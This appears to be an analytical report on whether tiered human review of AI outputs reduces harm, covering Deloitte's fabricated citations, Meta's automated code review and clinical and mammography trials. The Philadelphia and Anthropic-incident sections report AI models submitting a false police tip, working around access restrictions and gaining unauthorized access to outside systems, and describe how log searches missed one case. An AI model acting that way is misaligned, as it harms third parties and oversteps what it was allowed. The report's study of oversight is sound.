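In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to check the computer system behind its rules for penalizing jobseekers. The final report, dated July 2025, contained references to academic papers that don't exist and a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reports. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 on a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

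The project had two safeguards. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said its client had assessed and approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analyzing the system's code. Deloitte had also trained the whole team to review AI output against source materials.

But just before issuing the report, the team also used AI tools to shorten the summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. Deloitte called these "publishing related tasks." That label made completing a citation look as harmless as formatting one, but formatting rearranges facts that are already there, while completing may require a fact the model doesn't have.

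The client had not approved either job. In letters and emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, a senior official wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She also disputed Deloitte's claim that it had told the department what caused the errors.

Deloitte's report should have gone through a simple check that each cited work exists. It attributed two nonexistent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one of them on five different pages. A library search would have exposed both in a few minutes, and would also have flagged a real article by Terry Carney that appeared under the wrong title. But someone would have had to read that article, which is about conditions on welfare, to judge whether it supported the software design principles Deloitte cited it for.

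A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist at the Australian Financial Review, who contacted Deloitte and the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date. Deloitte then looked again and found more errors.

It is still unclear what the reviewers did. On 2 September, Deloitte wrote that people had reviewed the AI output before using it, and had corrected some errors but missed others. On 14 October, in a letter of apology from its Australian chief executive, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if someone looked only briefly at the footnotes. A record of who checked them, for how long and against which sources would settle this, and would show whether Deloitte needs a better procedure or has to get people to follow the one it had.

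Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a further review, after which the firm corrected the citations and the court summary. Deloitte maintains that its findings and recommendations didn't change. That may well be right, but it suggests that they were never based on some of the cited works. The firm's list of corrections includes a new disclosure of the approved code analysis, but not of the citation work that caused the problem.

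### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

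Nothing on Anthropic's side stopped the submission. The safeguard that worked was on the police site, where the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. That prevented harm, but it also left the police with no reason to look at the tip. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, by which time 81 days had passed. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the date. One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that authorities called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", though it puts the delay at two months.

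The task would have been hard to grade, because its worst credible error depended on which pages the agent reached. Filling in a form is harmless on a recipe site but not on a police site. An institution can grade such a task by the worst page the agent could plausibly reach, or restrict which pages it can visit. It can also let the agent fill in any form but require a person's approval before it submits one, as the bank does with its payments.

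Telling the model to stop is not a dependable substitute. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehavior, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and Fortune reports that the company is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. A bank that only rents a model can't retrain it, so it has to control what the model's software can submit.

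Keeping records doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or logs of what a model did, from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained the fourth case, from January. Staff came across this set only in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

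Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious, though a model checking logs from related models may miss some of the same problems they do. The bank could avoid such a search by recording which systems an agent could actually reach during each run. In the security tests, people thought the models were offline, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

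### Tools that staff use without approval

Slow gates give staff a reason to bypass them. If a letter waits two days for a reviewer, an employee can paste the file into a chatbot on a phone and have a reply in a minute. The bank's records would then show a letter written by a person, with no model version, tier or gate. The employee would also have sent a customer's financial details to a company that may have no contract with the bank.

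If staff take their most rushed cases outside the approved tool, the official figures can look better, because the drafts that remain in it are the ones people had time to check.

Official figures on AI adoption don't measure whether employees follow the rules. The share of US companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). These figures come from companies' own answers, and managers may not know which AI tools their staff use. Asking employees directly has a weakness too, because people who have broken a rule have good reason to deny it.

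The bank can get more honest answers if a "yes" doesn't reveal whether an employee used an unapproved AI tool. Each employee privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they have used such a tool for work in the past month. If 120 of 200 employees answer "yes," about 100 of those answers come from people who got heads. The other 20 come from the roughly 100 people who got tails, so about 20% of staff have used an unapproved tool. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 6% to 34%.

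If the figure is high, blocking websites will help only until employees switch to their phones, so the bank should first look at how long its own process takes. A request to register a Tier 1 use, such as rewording an internal email, should get an answer within a day or so. Employees who report their own workaround should face no penalty the first time, because their report helps the bank find the step that is too slow. Deloitte's team had an approved tool for one job but used other tools for another job without asking the client, which found out only after a newspaper asked questions.

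### What large companies disclose

Outsiders can't see most of these records, so they depend on what companies choose to publish. Saeri and colleagues examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They looked for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

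Among the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. For the top 1,000, the researchers estimate that 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% range of 54% to 70%. Five risks accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements. Companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it, but even in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable," most companies did not mention it.

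These figures count companies that recognized a risk as existing or relevant, whether or not they described doing anything about it. A company's publications may not reflect its controls, since it could have excellent gates and publish nothing, or have no gates and publish a page of principles. Of the 173 companies that received the researchers' email inviting corrections, only 16 responded.

Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. They cite research finding that listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after Britain introduced rules for reporting greenhouse gases. But emissions are much easier to compare than statements that a human is in the loop. A bank could make its disclosure easier to compare by publishing the share of planted errors it catches, along with the number and kinds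 of errors planted. If it left out the kinds, it could raise that share by planting easier errors.

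## Whether tiered controls reduce harm

Even perfect records of a bank's gates may not show whether its tiers prevent more harm than a simpler rule would. To find out, the bank could randomly divide its complaint letters into three groups. (The bank's figures remain illustrative.) In the first group, reviewers spend six minutes on each of the 200 letters per 1,000 that the tiering rules select. In the second, they spread the same 20 hours evenly across all the letters, spending 72 seconds on each. In the third, nobody reviews the letters, and staff spend the same 20 hours improving the tool's instructions.

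Specialists would then compare every letter with its file, without knowing which group it came from, and add up what customers had wrongly lost, which the bank would repay. Measuring compliance, such as the share of letters that followed the group's procedure, would not show which procedure best prevents harm, because all three groups could score 100% while sending very different numbers of harmful letters.

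The smaller the effect of tiering, the longer the trial must run. If 9 letters in 1,000 were harmful in the tiered group and 21 in the evenly reviewed group, about 1,600 letters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The bank writes that many in five weeks. If the evenly reviewed group had 10 harmful letters in 1,000 instead of 21, the trial would need nearly 150,000 letters per group, and the model would have changed several times before the trial ended.

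Nobody seems to have published this comparison for language model outputs in an institution. *Beyond Accuracy*, a recent paper on AI in public services (not the study of model overseers with the same title), looked at which outputs a system sends to reviewers, but didn't observe the reviewers' decisions or measure harm. The nearest evidence comes from a software company, a chain of clinics and a cancer screening program.

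### Code that no person reviews

Meta lets some changes to its software go live without a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that reviewers were falling behind as the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents.

Meta's RADAR system decides which code changes can skip human review. Many come from an AI tool that follows stored instructions for a particular kind of job, such as removing dead code. RADAR first checks that those instructions have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. A statistical model then scores how likely the new change is to cause one. Finally, a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that the code is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Changes that fail any step go to a person, and the rest wait for a while so that somebody can reject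 them.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the paper and put 331,720 of them into use. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often.

RADAR picks the safest changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of all changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. With such a score, the other 90% would cause incidents at about 7% of the rate of the flagged changes, even if nobody reviewed either group.

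Judging the tiers requires knowing whether human reviewers would have stopped the incidents that RADAR let through. According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If they are right, human review of the changes involved would have taken time without preventing any incidents, though such judgments are easy to get wrong in hindsight.

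Meta also relaxed its threshold, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety held up, but they give only overall rates, which could hide a modest rise after the threshold was relaxed. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be right, because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

The results cover changes written by people as well as by AI, so they don't isolate language model outputs. Meta can also reverse a faulty change, which a bank can't do with a letter it has already sent.

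### A model that checks clinicians

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship handle most visits. Its AI Consult tool, which used GPT-4o, reads the medical record as the clinician fills it in. A green light means no concerns, a yellow alert is a bell the clinician can ignore, and a red alert is a pop-up the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. Here the model checks and a person makes the decision, the reverse of the bank's arrangement.

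Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Penda gave half the clinicians an AI decision support tool, and independent physicians checked the records for clinical errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

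Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, but the result is more credible because outside physicians graded the visits. Grading by language models showed a larger benefit, with a 22% drop in treatment errors when GPT-4.1 was the grader. An institution that uses a model to grade its controls may therefore overestimate how well they work.

Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that about a third of visits without it contained an error. If only 2% of a bank's draft letters contain a harmful error, the same proportional reduction would prevent about one error for every 300 letters.

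Patients didn't clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinician did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at the same chain that measured harm more carefully. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without the tool.

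After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which is unusual. The most likely reason is that the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest, with an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

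Experts who read 2,000 of the records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had the tool. So a control can improve the documented work without detectably changing people's outcomes, at least over two weeks and in clinics that already had regular audits.

Experts in the trial examined 1,000 red alerts, the top tier of warning, and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Although the pop-up made clinicians acknowledge the warnings, the experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28% of cases.

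Neither study compared the three colors with a simpler design, such as showing every comment the same way. Penda's developers found that clinicians might start to ignore alerts when the threshold was too low, so they made the tool more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. The risk of ignored alerts is a good practical reason to use tiers, but it doesn't show that they work better than a simpler design.

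### One reader or two

The MASAI trial, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, compared tiered review with uniform review, although it used an image classifier instead of a language model. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others.

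*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the work involved. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the best measure of harm, interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due, so they include the cancers that the readers missed.

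| | Tiered reading with AI | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the tiered group and found 29% more cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial didn't show that tiering reduced missed cancers. It was designed to show that tiering wasn't much worse, which the researchers had defined beforehand as a rate no more than 20% higher. The upper end of the interval was just within that limit.

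But besides choosing the number of readers, the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms with higher scores, and radiologists could display these marks after their own first look. They also saw the scores and were told to call back women in about the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Any of this could explain the additional cancers found. A third group, with the same help from the software but two readers for everyone, would have shown whether screening was worse without the second reader.

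Hernström and colleagues note that the radiologists called back only 39% of the women in that top group, so they don't seem to have simply obeyed the software. Most of these radiologists were very experienced, and a bank can't assume that its complaint reviewers would be as independent.

Even the lowest tier in MASAI had a human reader, so the trial supports giving some cases less review but does not directly support giving them none. It also depended on an accurate risk score and on a cancer registry that eventually showed most of the mistakes, whereas no registry records wrongful refusals by banks.

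### The case against relying on reviewers

Critics of human oversight would object to adding a reviewer where the stakes are high. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which research on how people use them doesn't support. Green argues that this assumption makes flawed tools look safe, so the policies legitimize those tools and make it harder to hold officials accountable for choosing them.

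The bank could make this mistake with its own numbers. Suppose it will launch a tool only if no more than five harmful letters go out per 1,000 drafts, and 20 of every 1,000 drafts are harmful. If the bank assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the harmful drafts, it expects four to get through and approves the tool. But if reviewers catch only 30%, 14 get through. The bank would have rejected the tool and sent none of those letters if it had not relied on review.

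Green argues that agencies should justify a tool before they adopt it, instead of relying on the people who later work with it. That seems right, and tiered rules can include this step if the institution measures what share of errors its reviewers catch before launch. But Green's argument is about whether to adopt a tool, and it doesn't show that removing the reviewers from a tool already in use would make anyone safer.

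*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people working with AI, combining 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

A bank can't determine from an average over 106 experiments whether its own reviewers reduce harmful errors, especially since the experiments predate current models. Suppose employees make harmful errors in 4% of the letters they write themselves, the model makes them in 2%, and 2.5% of reviewed drafts contain one. Reviewed drafts are then better than employees' own letters but worse than the model's unreviewed ones, so the bank should drop the review because the reviewers are adding errors. If only 1.2% of reviewed drafts contained a harmful error, the bank should keep the review.

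MIT Sloan reports that researchers found combinations of people and AI tend to work better when the person alone outperforms the AI. Malone suggests that such a person is probably also better at knowing when to trust it. This is a difficulty for tiering, because as models improve, reviewers will outperform them at fewer tasks. The article recommends randomized experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and both together, since organizations tend to overestimate the systems they already have.

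*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the studies in the meta-analysis to see which gave participants feedback or practice. It argues that poor results partly reflect how little chance people had to learn when to rely on the AI. Reviewers at a bank have a similar problem because they rarely find out which of the letters they approved were wrong, and telling them which planted errors they missed would help.

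Penda's clinicians may have learned in this way. The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the first study, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that practice was improving. Some clinicians may also have learned what to write in the record to avoid the pop-up.

Another reply is to accept that a single reviewer is a weak safeguard and add others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes three layers of oversight and illustrates them with a tool that transcribes and evaluates job applicants. The transcription may be less accurate for some applicants, which could distort their evaluations. A recruiter can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant independently, people watching the whole system can switch the evaluation off, and a compliance team can also switch it off and propose a fix. The extra layers make sense because a recruiter who sees one applicant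 at a time would struggle to notice that the tool works badly for a whole group. But this is a proposed design, and its effect on harm is still an open question.

### How tiering could make things worse

The studies contain little evidence of delay, the most obvious danger of tiered controls. The median consultation at Penda lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. In MASAI, readers sent almost the same share of cases in both groups to a joint meeting of two radiologists. At Meta, review took 35% less time for the changes that RADAR handled. But these studies didn't track people whose cases waited in a high tier for a specialist, such as a bank customer who can't get her money back until one is free.

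Misplaced trust in a low tier is better documented. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared how well a language model and two intensive care specialists predicted which patients would suffer a dangerous loss of blood flow after bleeding around the brain. The model's average confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. A hospital would take a serious risk if it used those scores to decide which patients to watch less closely.

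The same model gave false reassurance less often than the specialists. Of the patients who went on to develop the complication, it rated 3% to 12% as low-risk, depending on the phase of the illness, compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. This was largely because it rated patients as low-risk less often overall, 22% of the time compared with about 40%.

The most worrying possibility is that tiers reduce checking of the same errors that people tend to miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software version used in MASAI on past mammograms from Norway. The software gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45% of the interval cancers, so more than half of the interval cancers would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule. Some of these cancers grow quickly after a clear screening,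 and no reader could have seen them. But the result suggests that the same cancers tend to be easy for both the software and radiologists to detect.

A newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening but still to only 44.5% of interval cancers. A bank could be misled in the same way if it tested its tiering rule only on errors that reviewers had already caught. The rule's test results could improve every year without the rule getting better at selecting the letters whose errors reviewers miss.

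MASAI may contain an example. Radiologists found more cancers overall in the tiered group but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be subtle on a mammogram. The numbers are small enough that this difference could be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that doesn't support the idea that the software scores lobular cancers too low.

Targeted review usually reaches far more harmed people than random review in tests that count them. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of hiring decisions that scored highest for bias reached 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while reviewing a random 5% reached 6%. However, the top 1% contained half of the harmed candidates, so expanding review from 1% to 5% of decisions added only about five percentage points. The paper describes the long tail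 of the queue as decisions that need no review, even though 45% of the harmed candidates were outside the top 5%.

A ranking used to choose answers for review can do worse than chance on one kind of error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, one ranking selected 93% of the answers with wrong figures for review but none of those with stretched findings. Selecting the same number of answers at random would have covered about a fifth of each kind.

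This is another reason for the bank to keep marking its random sample of letters. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), which studies how to send only selected parts of a decision to people, recommends full reviews of a random share of cases and separate audits for different groups. Its results come from past reviews and probably look better than results from live use would. They measure how much of a full human review the selected parts recover, not whether decisions improve.

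### How far the findings transfer

The table ranks the main findings by how safely an institution could apply them to its own language model outputs. The ratings are judgments, and an institution with unusual work might rank the findings differently.

| Finding | Bank | Court | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People often respond badly to a sound warning (Agweyu and colleagues) | Well | Well | Well |
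| A promise of review can get a bad tool approved (Green) | Well | Fairly well | Very well |
| Fewer readers for low-risk cases needn't mean many more misses (Gommers and colleagues) | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
| Some low-risk outputs can skip human review (Adams and colleagues) | For internal or reversible work | Poorly | For internal or reversible work |
| People with AI do worse than the better of the two (Vaccaro and colleagues) | Only after a local test | Only after a local test | Only after a local test |
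| A bias score finds harmed people efficiently (*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*) | Only after a local test | Poorly | Only after a local test |

The finding about warnings ranks first because it depends more on how busy people behave than on any particular model, and the physician trials of automation bias are consistent with it. The finding comes from clinics where a model checked clinicians' work, but a bank reviewer can click past a red flag on a letter as easily as a clinician can dismiss a pop-up.

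The MASAI trial is stronger evidence than Meta's figures, even though Meta's system handles language model outputs and MASAI's handles images. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the tiered group had easier cases, and the trial counted missed cancers instead of relying on the software's risk ratings. A bank comes closest to those conditions when it handles thousands of similar letters and can establish from its files which were wrong. Thirty credit memos a month are too few for such a comparison, and their outcomes take years to appear.

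Courts have the least evidence to draw on. They handle fewer similar cases, and often no later event proves a ruling wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, identifies only one field experiment that randomly gave judges AI risk assessments. Showing a judge a score about a defendant is quite different from deciding which AI-drafted orders need a second reader. For now, a court has better grounds for requiring checks that don't depend on predicting risk, such as confirming that every cited case exists.

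Green's criticism applies most strongly to public agencies, because people can't take their benefits claim elsewhere. But agencies have large archives of closed files in which the right answer is now known. They could run the three-group comparison on those files before launch, when an error that a reviewer misses can't cause anyone to lose benefits.
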